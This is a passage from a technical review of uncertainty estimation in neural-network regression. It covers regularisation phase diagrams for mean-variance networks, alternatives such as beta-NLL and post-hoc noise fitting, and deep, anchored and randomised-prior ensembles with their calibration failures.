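Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, studied how penalties change the result. They used one network for the mean, with weights θ, and another for the precision, with weights φ, and gave each its own L2 penalty:

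average loss + α‖θ‖² + β‖φ‖²

Both α and β can be any positive number, which makes it hard to cover all the combinations. Wong-Toi and colleagues therefore rewrote the objective with two numbers between 0 and 1:

ρ × average loss + (1 − ρ)[γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²]

Here ρ sets the weight on fitting the data relative to keeping the functions smooth, and γ is the share of the penalty that falls on the mean. The two forms have the same solutions when α = γ(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − γ)(1 − ρ)/ρ. There is no penalty at ρ = 1. Otherwise, the penalty falls only on the mean at γ = 1 and only on the precision at γ = 0.

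They drew a map of the fits with ρ on one axis and γ on the other, which they call a phase diagram, after the diagrams that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. It has five regions:

| Region | Penalties | Fitted mean | Fitted noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_Λ | Very strong overall | Almost constant | Almost constant |
| U_μ | Weaker, mostly on the mean | Flat | Absorbs the pattern that the mean misses |
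| O_Λ | Weak, mostly on the mean | Does not follow every target | Matches each residual, in spikes |
| O_μ | Weak overall, or mostly on the precision | Passes through almost every target | Close to zero |
| S | Between the others | Follows the main pattern | Follows real changes in the noise |

The same regions appeared in the same arrangement for simulated curves and for data on concrete strength, house prices, power plants and yachts, but the boundaries were in different places for different datasets. Some boundaries were sharp, so a small change in a penalty could turn a flat mean into one that passed through almost every point.

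A single training point is enough to show how this can happen. Take a target of 1, a mean w and a precision Λ, with the loss

½[Λ(1 − w)² − log Λ] + αw² + βΛ²

With α = 3.125 and β = 10⁻⁶, there are two local minima. The first has w = 0.20, a noise level of 0.80 and a loss of 0.40. The second has w = 0.99, a noise level of about 0.05 and a loss of 0.23. If the precision is always set to its best value for the current residual, a run ends at the first minimum when w starts below about 0.8 and at the second when it starts above. Two seeds that start on opposite sides of this threshold would therefore produce an underfitted model and an overfitted one, even with the same data and penalties.

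The same example produces a sudden jump. As α falls towards 2, the underfitting minimum moves up to about w = 0.5. Just below α = 2 it disappears, leaving only the minimum near w = 1.

### The field theory

To find out whether the regions depend on the details of the networks, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced both networks with arbitrary smooth functions, μ(x) and Λ(x), and the penalties on weights with penalties on the average squared slope of each function. Physicists call this kind of theory a field theory, where a field is a quantity with a value at every point in space.

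Any solution must balance the data against the penalties at every input. With one input dimension and evenly spread inputs, the conditions are

ρΛ(μ − y) = 2(1 − ρ)γ μ″

ρ[(μ − y)² − 1/Λ] = 4(1 − ρ)(1 − γ) Λ″

where the double dash marks the second derivative, which measures how sharply a curve bends. By the first condition, a penalised mean can miss the targets only where it bends. By the second, the noise level can differ from the size of the residual only where the precision bends.

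With no penalty (ρ = 1), the right-hand sides of both conditions are zero. Because the precision Λ is positive, the first condition then requires the mean to fit the data exactly. The second requires 1/Λ to equal the squared residual, which is now zero, so no finite Λ satisfies both conditions.

For a penalty on one part only, the proof uses a mean that passes through every target and a constant precision C. The residuals are zero and the slope of the precision is zero, so the objective becomes

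−(ρ/2) log C + (1 − ρ)γ × (average squared slope of the targets)

The second term is fixed, and raising C lowers the first term without limit, so there is no finite optimum at γ = 0 or γ = 1. Wong-Toi and colleagues conclude that both functions need a penalty.

However, the same expression also falls without limit for every γ between 0 and 1, because a penalty on slope is zero when the precision is constant. Two slope penalties therefore do not guarantee an optimum either. The paper's proof that a best solution exists for ρ and γ strictly between 0 and 1 also assumes that the precision stays within fixed limits, which may be as wide as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰.

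Penalties on a network's weights work differently, because a large constant precision requires some large weights or biases (the constants added inside a network). Wong-Toi and colleagues keep the precision positive with a softplus function, which is nearly a straight line for large inputs. The reward for high precision therefore grows only as the logarithm of the weights, while the penalty grows as their square. If the penalty covers every weight and bias of the precision network, the loss cannot fall without limit, even with no penalty on the mean. But if the mean interpolates the data, the penalty determines the fitted noise level. In the one-point example, an exact fit gives a noise level of (4β)^¼, whatever the real noise is.

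These failures also depend on having a single fixed dataset. With one noisy target per input, a flexible mean can fit the noise exactly. If we instead averaged the loss over endless fresh targets at each input, no mean could match them all, and the best precision for a correct mean would be one divided by the true noise variance.

### Six runs at each setting

Wong-Toi and colleagues trained six pairs of networks at each setting of ρ and γ, all with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. In each run, they trained only the mean network at first, then both networks together. For most datasets, every step used all the training examples, so data order had no effect and the runs differed only in their starting weights.

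The fitted functions varied most in the overfitting regions, O_μ and parts of O_Λ, as measured by the spread in their average squared slopes. But in O_μ, the fitted means from the six runs had almost the same error on test data, even though they bent differently between the training points.

At some settings, some networks overfitted and others underfitted, even though they had the same penalties and the same 64 points from a noisy sine curve. An average over the six runs would describe none of them well. Wong-Toi and colleagues compare the mix of outcomes to phase coexistence, as when ice and water exist at the same temperature.

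Variability was lowest at moderately strong penalties and rose again at the strongest ones. Wong-Toi and colleagues suggest that the starting weights still affect the very strongly penalised networks, but they did not test this. A strong pull towards zero should quickly erase the effect of the starting weights, but the way they wrote the objective may prevent this. When ρ and γ are both close to zero, the mean network gets almost no pull from either the data or its own penalty.

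### Does the spread show epistemic uncertainty?

Wong-Toi and colleagues solved the field theory by gradient descent on a grid of 4,096 points, also from random starts. At any given setting, all the runs reached essentially the same functions. They do not claim to have proved that the solution is unique.

This is hard to reconcile with how they interpret the spread between runs. They treat the penalties as prior beliefs about the two functions, so the best penalised fit is the most probable pair of functions given the data. They propose training several models from different starts and using the spread of their fitted means to measure epistemic uncertainty. In the field theory that spread is almost zero, which would imply almost no doubt about the mean, even with noisy data.

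This reading has two problems. Optimisation searches for the most probable functions, and the spread between runs does not measure how probable the alternatives are. If the plausible values of a quantity follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, every successful run ends at the peak, so the spread between runs is zero although the uncertainty is 1. Several peaks would produce some spread, but the share of runs that reach each peak need not match its probability.

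The grid also had a target at every point, whereas the networks were trained on only 64 of the 4,096 points. In the linear models described earlier, the initialisation affects the trained function only where the data leave it undetermined. The field theory has no such gaps in its data, so we should expect its runs to agree more closely. The spread between the networks may reflect the gaps in their data, the way their weights represent functions, or both, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

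An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023), was more cautious and listed as a limitation that the models account only for aleatoric uncertainty. The field theory reproduces the broad arrangement of the regions but does not explain why networks with the same penalties disagree.

### Searching along the diagonal

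Both papers propose trying only settings with ρ = 1 − γ. This line runs diagonally across the map, from very strong penalties to almost none, and in the experiments it passed through the stable region S. Searching N values each of ρ and γ would take N² settings, but searching along the line takes only N. Wong-Toi and colleagues leave it to future work to prove where the boundaries lie.

Along the line, the original penalties are α = (1 − ρ)²/ρ on the mean and β = 1 − ρ on the precision. At ρ = 0.9, for example, α is 0.011 and β is 0.1. The penalty on the precision is larger than the penalty on the mean whenever ρ is above one half.

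The 2025 paper compares this search with β-NLL, a modified loss that Seitzer and colleagues proposed. The next table shows average test errors over six runs, with standard deviations. The noise-level error is the average squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the residual.

| Dataset | Mean, diagonal search | Mean, β-NLL | Noise, diagonal search | Noise, β-NLL |
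|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine (simulated) | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.52 ± 0.07 |
| Concrete | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.55 ± 0.30 | 0.30 ± 0.51 | 1.09 ± 0.20 |
| Housing | 1.22 ± 0.00 | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.00 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| Power | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.37 |
| Yacht | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 1.33 ± 0.02 |
| Solar flux (climate model) | 0.29 ± 0.00 | 0.38 ± 0.00 | 0.12 ± 0.00 | 0.32 ± 0.00 |

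The diagonal search did better than β-NLL on most of the datasets, especially for the noise level. β-NLL did better on both measures for the sine curve and predicted the mean much better on Housing. The model that the search chose for Housing did no better than always predicting the average, which would give an error of about 1 because the targets are standardised.

The result for the sine curve suggests that the search did not always find the stable region. The errors of the mean and of the noise level are both 0.7968 to four decimal places. The noise level's error is measured against the size of the residual, so the two errors would be equal if the predicted noise level were almost zero. The chosen model therefore probably predicted almost no noise. The selection rule may be the cause. Wong-Toi and colleagues found the setting with the lowest training error for the mean and the one with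 the lowest training error for the noise level, then took the midpoint. Both training errors can be close to zero when a network interpolates, so this rule tends to favour overfitting.

The baseline figures are also inconsistent. The table above lists a β-NLL error of 0.69 ± 0.05 for the mean of the sine curve, but a fuller comparison in the same paper lists 4.41 ± 6.90. Between the 2023 and 2025 versions, the β-NLL error for the mean fell from about 850 to 0.32 on Housing and from about 340 to 0.01 on Yacht, while the figures for the diagonal search did not change. The advantage of the search over β-NLL is therefore much less certain than the failure of the unpenalised loss.

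That failure was not universal either. Wong-Toi and colleagues also trained ensembles of six networks with the plain loss. The predicted noise levels diverged to infinity on all three simulated datasets, but on the power-plant data the ensembles had the lowest errors of any method, at 0.018 for the mean and 0.009 for the noise level. A loss with no minimum can still produce a good model because training may stop well before the precision grows too large.

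### Changing the loss or the training schedule

β-NLL weakens the "rich get richer" effect. It multiplies each point's loss by the predicted variance raised to the power β, and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. (This β is not the penalty of the same name.) A point then pulls on the mean with a strength of Λ^(1−β)|r|. At β = 0 this is the plain loss, and at β = 1 the mean trains as it would with squared error. At β = 0.5, the value that Seitzer and colleagues recommend, all points pull equally hard once the precision has reached 1/r².

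β-NLL made runs more alike in a task where a network predicts how a robot arm will move an object. Over five seeds, the log-likelihood on test data (higher is better) was 18.72 ± 7.32 with the plain loss and 24.68 ± 0.08 with β = 0.5. However, ordinary squared error was best or tied for best at predicting the mean on all 12 standard datasets tested, compared with seven for β = 0.5. β-NLL also doesn't restore the missing minimum, because the best noise level is still the size of the residual, and a network that interpolates still reduces the noise level towards zero.

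Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, went further and stopped the noise level from affecting the mean at all. Their networks have shared layers that feed two outputs, one for the mean and one for the noise level. They replaced the pull Λr with r and kept the noise output's gradient from changing the shared layers. They prove that, for any given seed, the mean then gets exactly the same updates as in a network trained only with squared error.

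The mean therefore also has exactly the same seed variance as it does under squared error. The noise output can still be badly wrong. On the Boston house-price data, this method's log-likelihood was −17.4, compared with −0.97 for a model with a fixed noise level of 1, although this method did much better than the fixed-noise model on most of the 11 datasets.

Sluijterman and colleagues kept the plain loss and changed the training schedule. They revived Nix and Weigend's recommendation to start with a warm-up period that trains only the mean and holds the noise level constant. They also gave the mean and the noise level separate penalties. On a yacht dataset, the typical error of the mean was 8.87 with neither change, 3.31 with separate penalties, 1.00 with a warm-up and 0.92 with both. On building energy data, separate penalties alone reduced the error from 2.20 to 0.47.

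The best penalty on the variance was usually equal to the penalty on the mean or about ten times larger, and never smaller. This fits the part of the diagonal where ρ is above one half. After the warm-up, it made no consistent difference whether the mean kept training or stayed fixed. Finding the penalties required nested cross-validation, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. The reported errors vary over different splits of the data, so they do not measure how much two seeds would differ on the same split.

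### Fitting the noise level to held-out data

In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) doubt that the mean needs a penalty, since large networks often predict well even when they fit their training data exactly. They train the mean with squared error, freeze it, and then fit the noise level to held-out examples. Memorising the training data does not shrink the residuals on these examples to zero. If the two seeds in the first example had training residuals of 0.1 and 0.01 but typical held-out errors of 0.5, both would get a noise level of about 0.5.

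The older methods also did well in these experiments, provided that the mean was trained until it converged and all the noise levels were rescaled by a single factor fitted on held-out data. Without the rescaling, the noise levels were close to zero and the likelihoods were extremely poor, although the noise levels were often still larger where the errors were larger.

Jordahn and colleagues did not see the poor mean fits that earlier papers reported. They suggest that earlier researchers may have caused the poor fits by stopping training when the validation likelihood was best, before the mean had converged. Early stopping cannot explain the results of Seitzer and colleagues, whose networks still fitted a sine curve badly after 10 million updates. The problem may depend on the task, the architecture or the optimiser.

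Fitting the noise level afterwards often gave more consistent results between seeds. For the enthalpy of small molecules, the average loss over three seeds was −3.46, with a standard error of 0.02. The standard error was 0.17 for the plain loss and 0.44 for the method of Stirn and colleagues, and both had worse averages even after rescaling. On California house prices, however, β-NLL did better (0.434 against 0.519).

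A noise level fitted in this way still depends on the frozen mean, because the held-out examples can be used to estimate the size of a run's errors but do not correct its mean. For another molecular property, polarisability, the error of the mean was 0.077 with a standard error of 0.026, so the three seeds must have differed widely. The loss after fitting the noise level was also unstable, at −1.04 with a standard error of 0.30, while β-NLL reached −1.40 with a standard error of 0.01.

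## Can the spread across seeds serve as an estimate of uncertainty?

The spread of predictions across seeds is a plausible measure of uncertainty, because runs tend to agree where the training data determine the function and can differ where they do not. In one simple model, the spread equals the exact Bayesian uncertainty. In real networks, a wide spread is often a useful warning, but a narrow one is weak evidence that a prediction is right, because regularisation penalties can shrink the spread without adding information and all the runs can make the same mistake.

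### Deep ensembles and the variance split

Researchers had long averaged neural networks to improve accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, showed that such ensembles can also estimate uncertainty. By default they train five networks on the whole dataset, each with its own seed. In regression, every network predicts a mean and a noise variance for each input, using the loss described in the previous section. The ensemble predicts the average of the five means, with a variance that has two parts:

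total variance = average predicted noise variance + variance of the predicted means

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the five runs make these predictions at one input:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Noise variance | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

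The squared distances of the means from 1.1 are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 and 0, which average 0.04. The total variance is therefore 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which gives a standard deviation of 0.28 and, for a normal distribution, a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 1.65.

With five runs, the formula gives four fifths of the seed variance V(x) on average, because the runs' outputs lie closer to their own average than to the average over all seeds. Dividing the sum of squares by four instead of five corrects this and gives 0.05 here.

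A classifier predicts probabilities, so the split uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. The epistemic part is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. With two classes, if two networks both give the first class a probability of 0.5, the difference is zero. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5, but the difference is 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69.

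Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. Training to predict the noise level worked better than using the spread of five networks trained with squared error, which don't output a noise level. Combining the learned noise level with an ensemble helped most far from the training points. On ImageNet, an ensemble of five networks cut the error from 22.2% to 19.1%, and ten networks reached 18.7%. Training each network on a random resample of the data, as many older ensembles do, made results worse, perhaps because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

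### A model in which the spread is exactly right

Bayesian statistics provides a standard to compare the spread across seeds against. It starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each function is before we see any data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each function is afterwards.

The two-weight model from the second section allows an exact calculation. It computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. Suppose the weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance s². If the target has no noise, the training example fixes w₁ + w₂ at 2. Under this prior, the difference w₁ − w₂ is independent of the sum, so its variance remains 2s². The output at (1, 0) is w₁, which equals 1 plus half the difference, so its posterior mean is 1 and its posterior variance is s²/2.

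If we draw the starting weights from the same distribution and train without a penalty, gradient descent moves their sum to 2 and leaves their difference unchanged. The final weights of each run are therefore an exact random sample from the posterior. The variance across seeds at (1, 0) is σ²/2, which matches our earlier result of s²/2 with s² = σ².

With an L2 penalty and training to convergence, every run ends at the same weights and the spread is zero. The runs agree only because the penalty drives w₁ − w₂ to zero. The data still contain no information about this difference, so the uncertainty about the output at (1, 0) should be as large as before. If training stops after fitting the example but before w₁ − w₂ reaches zero, the spread lies between zero and s²/2.

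The example also shows that averaging over seeds removes the seed variance of the prediction but not our uncertainty about the true function. If we average a very large number of unpenalised runs, the average at (1, 0) settles at 1 and hardly varies from one ensemble to the next, but our uncertainty about the true value there is still s²/2.

### Anchored ensembles

Dropping the penalty is no solution when the targets are noisy, because the runs then fit the noise. Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, describe the choice as a dilemma between overfitting without regularisation and too little diversity with it. They propose a penalty on each run's distance from its own starting weights θ₀:

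loss = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (λ/N) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where N is the number of training examples. As the second section explained, such a penalty never erases the trace of the start. Here that is the purpose. Every run has a penalty that limits overfitting, but each has a different point to return to.

Their theorem states that the distribution of the trained weights can match the posterior under three assumptions:

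- the likelihood (how well each setting of the weights explains the data) has the shape of a multivariate normal distribution;
- the prior is normal;
- training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

The first assumption holds for the last layer of a network with normally distributed noise if the earlier layers stay fixed, but not generally for a whole network. The theorem also requires a particular distribution of starting weights, which is wider than the prior in the directions that the data constrain.

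The two-weight model shows why. Let the prior variance and the noise variance both be 1, and let λ = 1, which is the matching penalty. Training to convergence then gives:

| Method | Mean at (1, 1) | Variance at (1, 1) | Variance at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian answer | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| No penalty | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| L2 penalty | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchored, starts drawn from the prior | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
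| Anchored, with noise added to the target | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Without a penalty, every run passes through the noisy target, so the ensemble has no spread there. The L2 penalty gets the mean right but removes all the spread. Anchoring restores most of the spread at (1, 0), but not enough at (1, 1), because all the runs are fitted to the same noisy target. To match the posterior exactly, the sum of the starting weights would need a variance of 6 instead of 2. The right starting distribution therefore depends on the data, and Pearce and colleagues suggest approximating it with one variance chosen by cross-validation.

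They tested the method on Cart Pole, a control problem in which a program moves a trolley left or right to keep a pole upright. The program used the spread of ten small networks to decide when to explore. Over 1,000 attempts, anchored ensembles did no better than ordinary ones. Pearce and colleagues suggest that protection against overfitting may not help in an environment without noise. The test was small and provides little evidence about how good the uncertainty estimates were.

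### Randomised prior functions

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that, in a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, a run produces an exact sample from the posterior if it fits freshly perturbed targets and its penalty pulls it towards a random draw from the prior. The last row of the table is an instance of this result.

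They also gave a second version, which works better in their reinforcement-learning experiments. Each member of the ensemble gets a fixed random function p(x). Training adjusts another function f(x) so that the sum f(x) + p(x) fits the perturbed targets, and the penalty pulls the weights of f towards zero. The members agree where data are plentiful and keep some of their random differences elsewhere.

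In the noise-free two-weight model, let p have random weights (1, −1). It outputs 0 at (1, 1), so f has to supply the whole target of 2. With a very small L2 penalty on f, its weights converge to (1, 1), and the sum has weights (2, 0), the same result as starting from (1, −1) without a penalty. The spread at (1, 0) is again s²/2, even though every run has an ordinary L2 penalty and has converged. Training with a penalty can therefore preserve the spread if the penalty does not apply to p.

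Osband and colleagues studied programs that learn by trial and error. If such a program has never received a reward, every network in an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, and their agreement gives the program no reason to explore. Random prior functions keep the networks' predictions different in situations the program has not tried. In a deep network, the starting weights otherwise have to both express prior beliefs and make training work well, and the method separates these two roles.

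### Do ordinary wide ensembles sample from a posterior?

The exact match in the two-weight model does not hold for ordinary deep networks, even infinitely wide ones. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) explain why in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, building on an observation by Lee and colleagues. The spread of a wide ensemble trained with squared error depends on the covariance K of the initial functions and on the neural tangent kernel Θ. It matches a Bayesian posterior only if K and Θ are multiples of each other. In the two-weight model they are, since both are proportional to the dot product of the inputs. In a deep network, K equals only the last layer's contribution to Θ, so the initial functions lack the variance corresponding to the earlier layers.

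Bobby He and colleagues supply the missing variance by adding a fixed random function, δ(x) = ∇f₀(x) · θ\*, to each network's output. The weights θ\* are a fresh random draw, except in the last layer, where they are zero. In the infinitely wide limit, each trained network is then an exact sample from the posterior under a prior with covariance Θ.

The change keeps the ensemble's mean the same and cannot reduce its spread. In the notation of the second section, training removes the part of δ that the training inputs determine and leaves δ(x) − Qδ(X). This remainder is independent of the ordinary ensemble's variation in the limit, so its variance adds to V(x). Ordinary wide ensembles are therefore at least as confident as the modified ones.

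The modified ensembles, which are more cautious, did better on some unfamiliar data. He et al. trained ensembles on the first 700,000 flights of 2008 to predict delays. The modified ensembles were slightly worse than unmodified ones on the flights that came next, but better on flights from much later in the year. When trained on handwritten digits, they made about 0.2 percentage points more errors on new digits. On a mixture of digits and letters, however, their error was more than 15 points lower among predictions with at least 60% confidence. There was no clear difference when networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were tested on images of house numbers. The theory assumes a fixed kernel, which may describe that larger network poorly.

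### How wide should the spread be?

How reliable a Bayesian answer is depends on how reasonable its prior is. In the two-weight model, doubling the standard deviation of the starting weights quadruples the variance at (1, 0), even with the same data. Practitioners usually choose the size of the starting weights to make training work, so it need not reflect anyone's beliefs about the function.

In *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023), de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues argue that the usual weight decay and small starting weights make ensembles overconfident. Both favour functions with small weights, so the ensemble misses other functions that fit the data equally well. In an example with two classes arranged as interlocking crescents, the members of an ordinary ensemble all separated the classes in much the same way, and agreed in corners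 of the plane that contained no data. Their method instead learns a distribution of weights that is as broad as possible while keeping the training loss low. It ranked in the top three in every setting of a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, against more than thirty competitors.

But fitting the data is not enough to make a function plausible, so someone also has to decide how extreme a plausible function can be. In the two-weight model, the difference w₁ − w₂ can be any number, so counting all exact fits equally would make the uncertainty at (1, 0) infinite. De Mathelin and colleagues also restrict the set of functions, through the strength of the term that broadens the distribution and, in one version, a limit on the weights.

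### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

Practitioners usually choose the penalty that is best for one network and then use it for every member of an ensemble. This ignores the benefit of averaging. For squared error,

error of the average = average error of the members − variance of the members' predictions

If the correct value for the five runs above is 1.3, their squared errors average 0.08. The average prediction of 1.1 has a squared error of 0.04, and the difference, 0.04, is the variance of the means. A weaker penalty could therefore make each member worse but the ensemble better, if it increases the variance by more than it increases the average squared error.

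Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, measured the gain from tuning for the whole ensemble on four classification tasks. Each cell in the next table gives two test results for the ensemble, the first with weight decay tuned for a single network and the second with it tuned for the ensemble. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

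| Task (members) | Weight decay × 10⁴ | Errors | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (4) | 7.5 → 5.6 | 4.09% → 4.12% | 0.129 → 0.127 | 0.009 → 0.006 |
| NCI1 graphs (4) | 32 → 27 | 19.22% → 18.47% | 0.443 → 0.435 | 0.034 → 0.034 |
| Covertype table (8) | 0.56 → 0.18 | 3.31% → 3.16% | 0.084 → 0.083 | 0.001 → 0.004 |
| AG News articles (8) | 0.56 → 0.56 | 7.55% → 7.55% | 0.232 → 0.232 | 0.020 → 0.020 |

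The ensemble performed slightly better with a weaker penalty on three tasks, as we might expect from the formula. On Covertype, calibration got worse.

The second experiment tested temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one number to make its probabilities more or less confident. On CIFAR-10, choosing this number separately for each network improved the networks' calibration but harmed the ensemble's. Averaging already makes predictions less confident, so correcting every member first can leave the ensemble underconfident. Choosing one number for the whole ensemble improved calibration on three tasks but could worsen it on the graphs.

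Early stopping gave the most consistent benefit. Stopping all the networks when the ensemble stopped improving gave the ensemble fewer errors and a lower loss on all four tasks than stopping each network at its own best point. The networks trained for longer under the joint rule, and their individual losses and calibration generally got worse. Increased diversity doesn't seem to explain the benefit in general, since diversity rose only on the news articles, fell on Covertype and hardly changed on the other two tasks.

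Tuning a few settings for the ensemble is different from training the weights jointly on the ensemble's loss. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found that joint training works badly. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy on ImageNet when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. Joint training rewards differences between members, including differences that cancel in the average. For example, adding 10 to the first of the five means above and subtracting 10 from the second leaves the average at 1.1 but raises their variance from 0.04 to 38. After joint training, the spread may therefore have little to do with uncertainty.

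### Variation from the data

The networks in a deep ensemble are all trained on the same data, so the spread of their predictions doesn't include how much those predictions would change with a different training sample. For this reason, the unpenalised ensemble in the table for the two-weight model has no variance at (1, 1), even though a new noisy target would change every run's prediction there.

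Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much data-related variation the spread across seeds omits. They gave the training examples random weights, which imitates drawing a new dataset while keeping every example, and trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset. The variation within each ensemble comes from the seeds, and the variation between the ensembles' average predictions comes from the data.

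| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble's estimate relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions (900 images) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Dividing the last column by one plus the middle column suggests that an ordinary ensemble captures about 78% of the combined uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and 54% on the skin lesions. These are rough averages from fitted lines, and the share at a single input may be very different. But seeds accounted for more than half of the combined uncertainty on every task, which helps explain why deep ensembles are useful despite omitting the rest.

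Jain and Bates also prove that their combined estimate approaches a standard Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that the data identify its weights. Overparameterised networks violate the second assumption, which is part of why their seed variance is large. The measurements therefore support the ensemble more directly than the theorem does.

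### Errors that all runs share

The spread also cannot reveal an error that every run makes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) demonstrate this in *Position* with an ensemble trained on a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side. Regularisation kept all the networks from following the oscillations. Their predictions agreed closely there, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low where the predictions were worst.

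The error did show up in the other part of the variance, the fitted noise. A network that learns its noise level from its own errors cannot separate noise from an error in its mean. If the true noise variance is 0.04 and every mean is wrong by 0.5, the fitted noise variance will be about 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. The total variance may be about right, but a reader would mistake the error for noise and conclude that more data could not help, when more data or a weaker penalty might.

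Intervals based on the spread across seeds can be much too narrow. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), ten networks learned to imitate a physical simulation of a car's bumper beam. Their intervals should have contained 95% of the simulated values but contained 42% on average and 5% in the worst of five tests. Coverage reached 65% to 67% in three tests, partly because one seed had trained badly and its disagreement with the others widened the intervals. The networks shared a bias, and a missing noise term is unlikely to explain the low coverage because the correct values came from a simulation, not from noisy measurements.

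*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar failure in predicting a robot's movements. With an ensemble of independently trained networks, intervals that should have covered 68% of outcomes 100 steps ahead covered only 15%, and were about five times too narrow. An ensemble whose members shared some layers was twice as overconfident.

When measurements are noisy, intervals based only on the spread across seeds will probably cover too few of them. In *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), intervals of one standard deviation covered 42% of biomass values when they used only the spread, and 71% when each network also predicted a noise level. The second figure is close to the ideal 68%, but the largest errors were still larger than the predicted uncertainty allowed for. Across all the predictions, the standard deviation of the errors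 was 1.76 times what the ensemble had predicted.

Rescaling the spread can make it a better estimate of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) reports good calibration from ensembles of three and six networks after adjusting their intervals to cover 90% of known data. Those networks had also trained on different subsets of the data, so their spread included more than seed variance. But a single multiplier cannot correct a spread that is small where errors are large, and it may not suit new conditions. In the robot study, using a separate multiplier for each prediction distance worked best, but it met the target in only 17 of 36 cases for a model that had never seen the test episodes.

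### Does diversity itself help?

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still treats deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods, but notes that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. It is less clear whether that advantage comes from disagreement between the networks in an ensemble.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, split an image classifier's uncertainty into disagreement between networks and the average uncertainty of each network. Disagreement was higher on images from a different source than on familiar ones. But among images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, disagreement was almost the same for both kinds, so it added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar. They also found that one larger network could match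 an ensemble of four smaller ones, with improvements on many of the same images.

In a later study of nearly 600 ensembles, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of training networks to disagree more or less. Encouraging disagreement helped small networks but harmed large ones, and discouraging it in large networks often did no harm. Large networks are confident and correct on most images. If five networks all give the correct class a probability of 0.99, making them disagree mostly means making some of them worse.

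Diversity can still help if it is not gained by weakening the members. In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) searched for networks with different architectures that perform well as an ensemble. In one comparison, their ensemble beat a deep ensemble built from the best of 15,625 architectures, even though its members were weaker on average. In their later study, Abe and colleagues also found a slight gain from mixing architectures, but a much larger one from using stronger networks.

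Most of this debate concerns classification, where even a single network's probabilities reflect some uncertainty. A single regression network that predicts a mean and a noise level gives no separate measure of uncertainty about the mean. The finding that disagreement between classifiers adds little to the information in their individual probabilities may therefore not hold for regression, where the spread between runs can be the only sign that the data don't determine the mean.

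## Do the differences matter when test scores agree?

The choice of seed usually has little effect on a well-trained network's accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. On other inputs, such as damaged photographs or misleading sentences, runs with equal test scores can differ in accuracy by tens of percentage points. Even when average accuracy is equal, the seed can change the answer an individual gets.

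### Underspecification

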